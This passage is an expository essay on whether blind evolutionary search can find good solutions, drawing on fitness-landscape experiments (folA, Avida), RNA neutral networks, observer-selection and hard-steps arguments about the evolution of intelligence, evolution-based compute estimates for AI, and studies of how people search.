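About 93% of the versions didn't work. Papkou and colleagues removed the broken versions that had no working neighbours, which left a map of 135,178 versions with 514 peaks. Most of the peaks, 408, were less fit than the ordinary gene. The team classed 74 peaks as high, with at least 100 times the ordinary resistance to trimethoprim.

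Papkou and colleagues simulated a million climbs from random starting points. Despite all the poor peaks, 76.5% of the climbs reached one of the 74 high peaks, typically after five or six mutations. In a more realistic simulation that tracked individual bacteria and let competing mutations spread at the same time, 73.1% of 2,600 populations reached a high peak within 100,000 generations.

The number of peaks is misleading because most poor peaks attract very few populations. A peak's basin is the set of versions with some uphill path to it. The median basin contained 28 versions for poor peaks and 69% of the map for high peaks. Almost all working versions have one of two similar amino acids, aspartic acid or glutamic acid, in the middle position, and 78% of the climbs that reached a high peak began by acquiring one of them. The DNA codes for the two are also similar, so populations can easily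 switch between them, and the high peaks effectively share one large basin. In Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* (2023), the ecologist James O'Dwyer comments that nothing had guaranteed that the highest peaks would draw in most versions.

On average, the working versions in this experiment easily meet Maynard Smith's condition, which requires more than one neighbour that is at least as good. The map has 18,019 working versions and 161,015 pairs of neighbours that both work. Each pair counts twice, once for each member, so a working version has on average 2 × 161,015 / 18,019, or about 18, working neighbours. It has at most 27 neighbours, so about two thirds of them work, compared with 7% of all versions. One member of each pair is normally fitter than the other, so a working version has on average about nine fitter neighbours.

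This average makes evolution look slightly better than it is. Versions near a peak have fewer fitter neighbours, and those on a peak have none. Many neighbours also encode the same protein, because several DNA triplets can stand for one amino acid. *How far can you go?* counts 17,774 viable versions but only 1,630 different amino acid sequences among them, or about 11 versions for each.

Success also depended on where a population started. Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 climbs from each of 1,000 starting versions. For 209 of those versions, no climb reached a high peak. Climbs from the same starting version often ended on different peaks, so one could often predict that a population would become highly resistant but not which DNA sequence it would end up with.

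### Whether other landscapes are as easy to climb

*On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes* (Li and Zhang, 2025) compared *folA* with five other measured landscapes, including a yeast RNA gene, part of the coronavirus spike protein and a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone. Some of these experiments measured brightness or how tightly a protein bound, which Li and Zhang treated as fitness. They counted the top 14% of peaks in each landscape as high, to match *folA*, where 74 of the 514 peaks (about 14%) were high.

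Across the six real landscapes, the share of simulated climbs that reached a high peak ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%, compared with about 25% in artificial landscapes where every genotype had a random fitness. Some real landscapes were only slightly easier than random ones, so the success rate for *folA* can't be taken as typical.

Li and Zhang also found that the *folA* landscape has far fewer peaks than a random one, whereas Papkou and colleagues had thought the numbers were about the same. When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values on the same map, they got 5,913 peaks on average, more than 11 times as many as in the real landscape. When they shuffled only the values of the working versions, which may be a fairer comparison, they got 1,487. The *folA* landscape is therefore much smoother than it first seemed, which makes its high success rate less surprising.

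Smoothness depends on epistasis, which is how much a mutation's effect changes with the other mutations present. If each mutation always has the same effect, a population can acquire beneficial mutations in any order. In a 2006 experiment that Srivastava and colleagues describe, five mutations together made an *E. coli* enzyme much better at resisting an antibiotic. The five can be acquired in 120 different orders, but resistance increased at every step in only 18. In the other 102, at least one mutation was harmful when it occurred, even though it was part of the best combination.

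Many uphill routes to a peak may exist even when most routes include a downhill step. In the *folA* landscape, only about 1% of the shortest routes to a high peak nine mutations away go uphill at every step. But nine mutations can occur in 362,880 orders, so about 3,600 routes do.

A landscape can have several peaks only if it contains at least one lock-and-key trap. But Srivastava and colleagues note that with many genes, nearly every pair can form such a trap while the landscape still has only one peak. The effect of a trap therefore depends on whether there is a way around it.

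Suppose an organism has 20 separate lock-and-key pairs. Each pair can settle into a good or a poor combination, and a pair in the poor one is trapped, because single uphill steps can't turn one combination into the other. If each pair has an even chance of reaching the good combination from a random start, all 20 will be good in only about one climb in a million, but on average ten will be. A population on such a landscape will almost never reach the highest peak, but it will usually end up with a genotype much better than a random one.

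In completely random landscapes, by contrast, an average peak's basin contains about 53% of all genotypes when each position has four options and the genotypes are long, according to Srivastava and colleagues. Basins this large don't necessarily make the landscape easy to search, because a population may not take the right path even if one exists. A genotype with nine positions has 27 neighbours, so in a random landscape it is a peak if its score is the best of 28 random scores. An average peak is therefore no better than the best of 28 genotypes picked at random, as we would expect from No Free Lunch.

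Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose measuring how difficult a landscape is by where populations actually end up. Their measure is

R = 1 − sum over all peaks of (chance of reaching the peak × its fitness relative to the highest peak).

Suppose a landscape has two peaks, with fitness 1 and 0.4. If 70% of populations reach the higher one, R is 1 − (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.18. If only 30% do, R rises to 0.42, although the peaks haven't changed.

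Li and Zhang call ruggedness a major determinant of whether climbs reach high peaks, while Srivastava and colleagues call it a poor predictor of whether peaks are accessible. Both can be right, because they made different comparisons. Li and Zhang found that climbs succeed less often as more random noise is added to a landscape that generally slopes towards one best genotype. Srivastava and colleagues compared different kinds of landscape, and landscapes with the same number of peaks can have very different networks of paths.

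### Whether partial successes have to pay

Biologists can rarely change whether the intermediate steps towards an organ are useful. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, made the equivalent change in Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. Each population had 3,600 programs. The first programs had 50 instructions each, 15 that did the copying and 35 that did nothing. Since there are 26 kinds of instruction, there are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of this length.

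An organism got extra computing time if it could perform any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 zeros and ones. The hardest operation, EQU, compares two strings and writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, so 0110 and 0011 give 1010. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions. The easiest operations doubled an organism's rate of getting computing time, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

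| Operations that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and most of the others (one or two left out) | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tested more programs, averaging 21.5 million different ones against 12.2 million for those rewarded for everything. A success rate of a few per cent could easily produce no successes in 50 populations, so the result doesn't show that EQU never evolves without intermediate rewards. But the difference between 0 and 23 successes in 50 is far too large to be due to chance.

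The search needed some useful intermediate steps, but no particular one was essential. Lenski and colleagues tried every way of withholding the reward for one or two of the eight simpler operations, and EQU evolved in at least one of the ten populations each time.

In one successful population, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the ability. Like Behe's mousetrap, the program failed at its task if any of these 35 parts was missing. But 22 of the 35 were also needed for simpler operations that already earned rewards, and a single mutation added EQU to the existing program. This is direct evidence that a system that depends on all its parts can evolve by small steps.

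Of the 111 steps that led to EQU, 18 were harmful when they occurred. The mutation just before EQU appeared disabled one of the simplest operations and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genotype. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, the ability disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been necessary. The same was true in two of the other 22 successful populations. Evolution can occasionally escape a local optimum this way, because a harmful variant can survive briefly and acquire a second mutation that more than makes up for the first.

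Lenski and colleagues expected the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing an operation that could be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler operations went unrewarded. The reply is fair, because they were testing whether intermediate rewards matter. But the experiment doesn't show how often such rewards occur in nature. Avida's rewards were also very large, with even the smallest doubling an organism's computing time, so a useful new operation would spread much faster than the sheep's warm wool, which gave a 10% advantage.

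### When many genotypes produce the same form

Evolution can also change a genotype without changing the organism. Biologists have studied this most closely in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA whose strands fold when letters in different parts of the strand pair with each other. Suppose a fold needs a G in one place to pair with a C in another. Changing the C to a U keeps the two places paired, because G can also pair with U. Changing the G to an A then gives A and U, which also pair. The two mutations have replaced both letters, and the strand has kept its fold throughout.

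Genotypes that produce the same form and are connected by single mutations make up a neutral network. A population can drift through this network without losing fitness and reach new neighbours, which greatly reduces the risk of getting trapped. Suppose again that fitness is random, but that all genotypes with the same form share one score. A network that borders on n other forms is a peak only if its score is the best of n + 1, and the probability of that is 1/(n + 1). A single RNA sequence with 12 letters has 36 neighbours, so even if they all have different forms, its chance of being a peak is 1 in 37. For a network that borders on 500 forms, the chance is 1 in 501.

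Srivastava and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave forms random fitness values in three biologically realistic models and chose the fittest form at random. Uphill or level paths to that form were still common. Because neighbouring forms had unrelated fitness values, the paths must have come from how the genotypes were arranged.

RNA models also suggest that most forms are close to any given genotype, a property known as shape-space covering. If so, a population could ignore most of the space, but the neighbourhood left to search may still be enormous. There are about 10^60 RNA sequences with 100 letters, and about 4 × 10^24 of them lie within 15 changes of any given one. Testing them blindly would take far too long, so covering helps evolution only if a population can find its way to the right part of the neighbourhood.

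Neutral networks can also slow a search. One model that Srivastava and colleagues discuss uses biomorphs, the branching figures that Dawkins bred on his computer for *The Blind Watchmaker*. About 32% of simulated populations were still wandering after a million steps, and the rest stopped on a local peak. Paths to the target form often existed, but very few populations reached the target.

*Evolutionary Dynamics in a Simple Model of Self-Assembly* (Johnston, Ahnert and colleagues, 2011) uses square tiles to model how molecules assemble themselves. Each edge of a tile has a colour, numbered from 0 to 7. Colour 1 sticks to 2, 3 to 4 and 5 to 6, while 0 sticks to nothing. The process starts with one tile of the first type and adds random tiles wherever they stick. With two types of tile, a genotype consists of eight edge colours. Each colour takes three bits, so there are 2^24 genotypes, or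 about 17 million.

This model shows why a larger space needn't be harder to search. If all four edges of the first tile are 0, nothing sticks to it, and the result is a single square whatever the second tile looks like. One genotype in 4,096 (2^12) has such a first tile. Adding a third type of tile multiplies both the total number of genotypes and the number with such a first tile by 4,096, so these genotypes are as common as before. For more complicated shapes, the extra tile may sometimes interfere with assembly, but the difficulty still depends on how much of the genotype has to be right, not on its total length.

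The same arithmetic favours simple forms. About 1 genotype in 4,096 produces a shape that requires particular values in 12 bits, but only about 1 in a million produces a shape that requires them in 20. Random mutation therefore produces simple shapes far more often than complicated ones, even before selection acts. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2022 paper by Johnston and others that uses this bias to explain why biological structures are so often simple and symmetric. The universal distribution similarly gives simpler outputs higher probability, and some researchers think neural networks have a similar bias.

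Natural RNA provides some evidence for this effect. According to Srivastava and colleagues, a 2015 study used random RNA sequences to accurately predict the properties of natural RNAs that don't code for proteins. The predictions should have been poor if selection had picked out rare shapes. Small differences in shape may not matter much for what these RNAs do, so evolution could use common shapes.

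A bias towards common forms can also keep evolution from finding better ones. In a simulation with 12-letter RNAs, a population could reach two improvements, one common and one rare. Even when the rare one was fitter, the common one could take over the population because it turned up first. So the bias helps evolution find something useful, provided that a simple or common form is good enough.

In 2024, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram described an even simpler model, in which a rule colours row after row of cells, starting from a single coloured cell. Fitness is the number of rows before the pattern dies out. Each mutation changes one entry in the rule, and the model keeps the change if the pattern lasts at least as long as before and still dies out eventually. Long periods without improvement alternate with sudden jumps, and some of the resulting patterns last a long time in ways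 that nobody would have designed. Wolfram thinks the search succeeds because simple rules can behave in many different ways and the goal is loose. The goal doesn't specify how a pattern should last, so the search has more ways to succeed than it would if it were looking for one particular pattern.

### Small maps and artificial worlds

The largest measured landscapes are still tiny. The *folA* experiment covered nine DNA letters, which code for three amino acids. The gene has 477 letters that code for amino acids, so mapping them all would mean testing 4^477, or about 10^287, versions. Papkou and colleagues chose these three amino acids because mutations there often cause resistance, and they warn that another choice could have produced a different landscape.

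Nobody knows whether larger maps would make evolution look easier or harder. Adding positions, or options at each position, can open detours around a trap. But Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations in which extra options made a population less likely to reach the highest peak. The extra options created more uphill paths to that peak, but paths to other peaks multiplied even faster. Small maps also can't rule out the very long climbs that Kaznatcheev studied, because those become a serious problem only when many genes are involved.

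Measurement errors probably make real landscapes look harder to search than they are. If two neighbours are almost equally fit, an error can reverse their order and create a false peak. Papkou and colleagues had little power to detect fitness differences below 5%, and 11% of neighbouring versions differed by less than that. When they treated these differences as neutral, populations still reached high peaks, but took longer.

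These maps also hold the environment fixed. Some of the high *folA* peaks protect the bacterium against a chemically modified version of trimethoprim, but at least one doesn't, so changing the drug would make some of the best versions poor ones. Changing conditions can help a search as well as hinder it. In one simulation that Srivastava and colleagues mention, changing conditions helped gene-exchanging populations escape from low peaks.

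The *folA* map is also of limited use in the dispute over counting arguments, because it covers only variants of one working gene. It shows that this gene has many useful neighbours, but not whether small steps can connect it to a protein with a different shape and function. Gelernter could accept every measurement and still deny that evolution can produce new kinds of protein. To test that claim, biologists would have to trace paths between proteins that are much further apart.

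Simulations can cover longer paths, but only under conditions that people have chosen. Lenski and colleagues chose the nine operations and their rewards, and wrote an ancestor that could already copy itself. The RNA models use a simplified account of folding and usually assign fitness at random. Researchers can vary such assumptions to find out which ones a search needs, as the Avida experiment did with intermediate rewards, but they have to study organisms to find out which assumptions hold in nature.

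## What the evolution of intelligence and human discovery show

Evolution produced human brains, and people have used those brains to find laws of nature among an enormous number of conceivable ones. By counting arguments, both searches should have failed. They are harder to interpret than an experiment because nobody can repeat them and because, if one had failed, there might be nobody to report it.

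### Two arguments from the evolution of intelligence

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers can probably do so too. Moravec drew an analogy with flight: birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aircraft. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two forms of this argument.

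One form of the argument is that evolution produced human intelligence, so intelligence can't be very hard for evolution to find. If so, it isn't extremely difficult for engineers either, and they will probably manage it before long. This amounts to claiming that a search through the possible algorithms can find one for human-level intelligence without too much trouble. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the step from evolution to engineers needs its own evidence about how good engineers are. Anyone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the argument, because such engineers could solve even problems that were hopeless for evolution.

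The other form of the argument is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the work of natural selection, so engineers could breed an intelligent program without understanding how it works. This assumes less about engineers' abilities but requires far more computing power.

Both forms assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom object that evolution's success here can't establish this, because of an observer selection effect. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their planet, however rare such successes are.

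### One planet in ten or one in 10^20

Suppose there are 10^22 planets with life. On the easy hypothesis, intelligence arises on one in ten of them, giving 10^21 civilisations. On the hard hypothesis, it arises on one in 10^20, giving about 100. Either way, every civilisation that studies its own past will find that evolution led to intelligence on its planet. Finding intelligence on a randomly chosen living planet would favour the easy hypothesis by 10^19 to 1, but Earth was not chosen at random.

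The conclusion depends on how we should reason about our own existence, which philosophers dispute. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. On both hypotheses, all of these beings live on planets where intelligence evolved, so you are equally likely to find yourself on such a planet on either one. If you began with even odds, your odds should stay even.

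Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers like you. The easy hypothesis implies 10^19 times as many civilisations as the hard one, so if you started with even odds, they become 10^19 to 1 in its favour. If biologists then found evidence that favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion to one, you should still prefer the easy one by ten million to one.

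Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, heads and tails were equally likely before you saw your room number. Everybody is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, tails was 100 times as likely as heads before you saw your room number, because it creates 100 times as many people. After you see the number, heads and tails are equally likely.

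Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the answer can depend on the choice of reference class. If the class includes only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, the room number provides no evidence. The Self-Indication Assumption settles factual questions almost without evidence. If you give any initial probability to the idea that the world contains infinitely many observers like you, the assumption makes you certain of it. People who accept such consequences can consider the evolutionary argument nearly safe from the objection, but everyone else has to examine the details of the evolutionary record.

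The example also assumes a universe large enough for intelligence to arise somewhere under either hypothesis. If there were only 10^10 planets with life, the chance that any observers existed would be 1 in 10^10 under the hard hypothesis. Our existence would then be strong evidence against that hypothesis, unless we refuse to treat it as evidence.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter refused to treat life's existence on Earth as evidence that life starts easily. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) presents his reasoning as an application of Bayes' rule. Carter assigned a probability of 1 to finding life on Earth, whether life starts easily or not, so finding it leaves the initial probabilities unchanged. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises an objection by Whitmire, who argues that Earth can represent other planets of its kind because it was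 indistinguishable from them before life began.

This objection isn't convincing on its own. Before a raffle is drawn, Alice's ticket is also just like the others, but if you only ever meet winners, meeting her doesn't help you estimate how many tickets won. Earth's early history would make Earth a fair sample only if somebody had chosen the planet for a reason unrelated to the outcome.

### Abilities that observers didn't need

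Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the selection effect covers only what observers need in order to exist. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats use to find their way in the dark. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. People would have existed without echolocation, so finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

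This limits how far observer selection can help a counting argument. By Gelernter's calculation, the whole history of life had a 1 in 10^37 chance of producing one promising mutation. Dawkins's 10^20 planets would raise this only to 1 in 10^17. A vastly larger universe could make such luck likely somewhere, but observers would be sure to find it only in the steps that led to them. They shouldn't expect to also find bats with echolocation and bacteria that can break down penicillin. Observer selection may therefore hide how hard it was to evolve intelligence, but it doesn't give us reason to think that evolution in general was a series of lucky draws.

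Some of the abilities that make up intelligence also evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and one crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Observers could have existed even if octopuses had never become clever, so these cases suggest that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to complex learning without extraordinary luck.

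They don't show that the worm was easy to evolve. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024). But Shulman and Bostrom point out that all these eyes use proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of the worm may likewise have made intelligence possible later, and that feature could have taken any amount of luck to evolve.

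The cases also provide little evidence about the step from a crow to a person. Shulman lists three possibilities in a set of slides. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to reach, it may be a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus, or observer selection may have favoured planets whose first brains happened to be easy to extend. An octopus brain might also work in a way that can't be developed much further, just as a chess program can't be extended into a general intelligence.

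People now occupy the niche for clever tool users and have caused many extinctions, so the first species to fill that niche may prevent others from following. Observers would then usually find themselves alone, even if the step was easy enough that we might otherwise expect it to have happened more than once.

### What the timing of evolution shows

Carter found another clue in the time evolution took. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in about a billion years, so human intelligence appeared rather late in the time available. Carter saw no reason why intelligence should typically take about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it typically took far less time, people should have appeared much earlier. The remaining possibility is that it typically takes far longer. In that case, most planets would become uninhabitable before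 intelligence evolved, and on the few where it did evolve, it would usually appear late.

He suggested that the path to intelligence includes a few hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the planet has. Suppose a hard step takes m years on average. Its chance of happening within a much shorter time t is about t/m. For n such steps that have to happen in order, the chance that all of them happen by time t is about

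t^n / (n! × m₁ × m₂ × ... × mₙ).

Among planets that succeed within the total time available, T, the share that finish by time t is this chance divided by the same expression with T in place of t. The average times m cancel, leaving (t/T)^n. The timing is therefore evidence of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard they were.

The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. We only hear about the attempts that succeed. In those attempts, a lock that normally takes ten hours takes about a quarter of an hour on average, and so does one that normally takes 100 hours or a million years.

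On planets where evolution completes all n hard steps within the available time T, the average time left afterwards is T/(n + 1). With four hard steps and 5.6 billion years available, that is 1.1 billion years, about what Earth has left. With seven steps, only about a fifth of these planets would have finished as early as Earth did, and with 100 steps, only about 1 in 3 billion would have. Luck on this scale therefore can't have helped evolution at hundreds of points, although it may have helped at a few.

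Several hard steps are even less likely to have occurred in recent history. Suppose there were five and the last one produced human intelligence. The other four could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in this period. This suggests that most of the changes that turned an ape's brain into a human one didn't require extraordinary luck, though one of them may have.

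But timing can't show how often evolution quickly settles on a design that blocks later progress. If the first nervous systems to evolve usually couldn't support high intelligence and crowded out better designs, most planets would never produce it, yet the successful ones would show no delay. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* suggests that something similar may apply to the genetic code. Simpler codes might have been easier to evolve but might have limited how complex life could later become.

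*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates the difficulty of four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. It concludes that the expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, "perhaps by many orders of magnitude". The timing can't distinguish a hard step from a practically impossible one, so the size of that excess must come from the paper's starting assumptions.

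They gave equal weight to every power of ten in the range of possible times for a single step. If that range runs up to 10^100 billion years, then after the evidence has ruled out most of the short times, about four fifths of the weight above ten billion years lies beyond 10^20 billion years. If the range stopped at 1,000 billion years, none of the weight would lie that far out.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a counting argument to justify considering such long times. A protein with 300 amino acids has over 10^285 possible shapes, and finding the right one by trying them blindly would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold within seconds because evolution has selected sequences whose physical forces guide them into shape. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that chemistry may have had no such guidance before life began. That is a good reason not to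 rule out extremely long times, but it isn't evidence that any step took that long.

Other assumptions give a much weaker result. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) also allows for observer selection, but finds odds of only 3 to 2 in favour of intelligence being rare. It suggests that life would often reappear if Earth's history started again.

### Whether evolution was waiting for oxygen

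Carter dismissed the idea that evolution was fast but something had delayed it, because he couldn't think of a reason for the delay. Mills and colleagues, who study the history of the Earth and of life, think conditions on Earth caused it. People can't live permanently where there is less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere didn't reliably reach that level until around 400 million years ago, so Earth has been suitable for people for only the last 9% of its history. Complex cells and animals need much less oxygen, but even they probably couldn't have appeared in the first half of Earth's history.

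On this view, each step may have been fairly likely once conditions allowed it, and people appeared late because oxygen-releasing microbes had to change the atmosphere first. Mills and colleagues argue that this change may have been more or less inevitable once those microbes existed.

They also question the usual reason for calling a step hard, which is that it happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the ancestors of chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture light, only once, over a billion years ago. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures independently, about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If those three species had lived and died out a billion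 years ago, nobody would know the step had happened twice.

Alternatively, the first success may have prevented a second. The first life to spread across the planet could have outcompeted any newcomers, and it later filled the air with oxygen, which probably made it impossible for life to start again in the same way. So a single origin of life is weaker evidence that starting life is difficult than it seems.

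In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson (2025) accepts that any given step could have waited for suitable conditions, but objects that this doesn't explain why the major steps are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, or why the time between them is similar to the time Earth has left. Mills and colleagues put the average gap between five popular candidate steps at 0.84 billion years, with the longest gap only two or three times the shortest.

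Carter's model predicts equal gaps on average, but not even gaps on any one planet. If five steps happen at random times within 5.6 billion years, they create six gaps, the shortest averaging about 0.16 billion years and the longest about 2.3 billion. The actual steps are more evenly spaced than we would expect from random timing, perhaps because people considered spacing when they chose which steps to list. Their evenness therefore isn't strong support for hard steps.

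Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. He infers from the apparent emptiness of the universe that civilisations visible from far away must be extremely rare, perhaps one per million galaxies. If life and intelligence are common, something else must stop nearly all intelligent species from becoming visible. Mills and colleagues reply that most people who look for signals from other civilisations don't find the silence surprising, because they have searched so little of the sky. This reply is reasonable for faint radio signals, but less so for civilisations that would spread across whole galaxies.

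Mills and colleagues say they haven't falsified the hard-steps model. They have shown that our late arrival doesn't require any step to be improbable, and their alternative is testable. If they are right, telescopes should find oxygen in the atmospheres of many older Earth-like planets, whereas such atmospheres should be rare if the evolution of oxygen-producing microbes was a hard step.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, take almost the opposite view. They think the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language are hard steps because of their structure. A genetic code is useless without the molecules that read it, and the genes that describe those molecules are written in the code. The code and the molecules therefore can't improve one at a time and have to develop together. They argue that a simple local search can't in general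 solve this kind of problem.

They describe this as a conjecture. If true, it would be a serious problem for the argument from evolution, because observer selection could hide how unlikely both steps were. But the Avida experiment showed that interdependent parts can evolve through simpler functions. For language, Mills and colleagues note that tool use, learning across generations and communication all exist in other animals. To show that language was a bottleneck, one would have to show that no series of cruder languages leading up to it could have been useful.

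### The computation that evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution if intelligence isn't hard to evolve. They put the number of nerve cells that exist at any one time at about 10^25, about a tenth of them in insects. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take as much computing power as simulating 10^34 nerve cells in real time. A very simple model of a nerve cell needs about 1,000 calculations a second, more abstract models need as few as one, and the most detailed need about 10^10.

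Shulman and Bostrom estimated a total of 10^31 to 10^44 calculations a second, although their inputs seem to put the lower end at 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time could do 10^16. They thought that even a century of progress at the usual rate wouldn't be enough without large gains in efficiency. Such gains are likely, because much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, but they couldn't say whether engineers might reduce the total by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

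The best-known later estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI forecasting, which used biology to guess how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. One of her guesses was the total that all animals' nervous systems had performed since the first nerve cells, about 10^41 calculations. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23, so this is a billion billion times as much. (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, gives her figure as 10^45.)

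Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, checked Cotra's estimate against the energy Earth receives from the Sun. If living things had used all of that energy to calculate as efficiently as a human body does, they could have done about 2 × 10^40 calculations. At the efficiency of a human brain, they could have done 6 × 10^40. Ahuja and Schmidt intended both figures as upper limits, yet both are slightly below Cotra's total. Their work is a draft, but it suggests that her figure isn't far too low as a count of the calculations nervous systems did. They also mention the objection that a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings as well, which their check doesn't address.

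Cotra's report forecast human-level AI for around the 2050s, which now looks too late to many forecasters. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the evolution estimate had little to do with this. Her highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out, and using only the most plausible one, based on the human brain, would hardly have changed the date. The main mistake was assuming that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was around 200%. AI companies have made progress by training neural networks rather than rerunning evolution, so nobody has tested how much computation a rerun would take.

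The estimate of 10^41 calculations also covers only one planet, on which intelligence did evolve. If intelligence evolves on one living planet in ten, a rerun would need about ten attempts on average, or 10^42 calculations. If it evolves on one in 10^20, that rises to 10^61. So 10^41 can't be used as an upper limit on the calculations needed to find intelligence by evolution without first answering the objection from observer selection.

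### Peirce's lucky physicists

Human discovery seems to be a second successful search. In lectures in 1903, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce pointed out that a physicist who wants to explain something could think of "trillions of trillions" of hypotheses, only one of which is true. Yet after a dozen guesses at most, the physicist comes close to the right one. A dozen random guesses among 10^24 hypotheses would have about a 1 in 10^23 chance of including the true one.

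Peirce concluded that the guesses aren't random, because the human mind has a natural tendency to think of true theories. He compared this tendency to the instinct of a newly hatched chick, which pecks at food without first considering everything else it might do. He had earlier suggested that natural selection gave people their basic ideas of space, time and force, since even simple animals need to deal with these.

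But Peirce probably exaggerated how quickly physicists succeed. People held mistaken theories of motion for nearly two thousand years before Galileo and Newton. Kepler tried several shapes for the orbit of Mars before he settled on an ellipse, and he already had Copernicus's theory and Tycho Brahe's measurements. Counting only a physicist's last dozen guesses leaves out most of the search. The history of science also overrepresents successes, because textbooks describe few of the problems that physicists gave up on.

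An inborn tendency also explains some discoveries better than others. Ancestors who could predict the path of a thrown stone had an advantage, but none of them had to predict how an electron behaves. Physicists arrived at quantum mechanics even though it conflicts with ordinary ideas about objects. This must be partly because people build on earlier theories and use experiments to find where those theories fail, which is a form of cumulative search.

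### How people search

Psychologists have studied this on a small scale. Bramley and colleagues (2017), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, asked people to work out which parts of a system affected which others. Participants could switch parts on or off and see what happened to the rest. If no part can affect itself through a loop, there are 543 possible diagrams of causes and effects for four parts and about 4 × 10^18 for ten, which is far too many to compare.

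Bramley and colleagues proposed that people keep a single diagram in mind and change it a little when it doesn't fit the latest evidence. This is a local search. In a diagram of ten parts, each of the 45 pairs can be unconnected or connected in either direction, so at most 90 other diagrams differ from it by one pair. Three experiments supported the proposal, in that people's answers depended on their earlier beliefs as well as on the evidence.

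Such a search takes little effort, but someone who starts with a bad diagram may never find the right one. The experiments also used only a few parts, so they are better evidence of how people search than of whether the method still works in an enormous space.

Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, studied what people already know when they start a new game. They designed a simple game with platforms, ladders, a key and a door, which new players finished in about two minutes. In other versions, they kept the rules but disguised the objects, so players could no longer tell by looking that a ladder was for climbing or that spikes were dangerous. When enough of these cues were removed, players took over 20 minutes.

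Every version had the same number of possible move sequences, about 10^70 if a game requires 100 choices among five moves. People playing the original version were fast because they could ignore nearly all of them. General ideas, such as that the screen contains separate objects and that things that look alike behave alike, mattered more than knowing what a particular object was. Such assumptions are a form of inductive bias, and they help only if they match the world, as they usually do for real ladders and spikes but didn't for the disguised ones.

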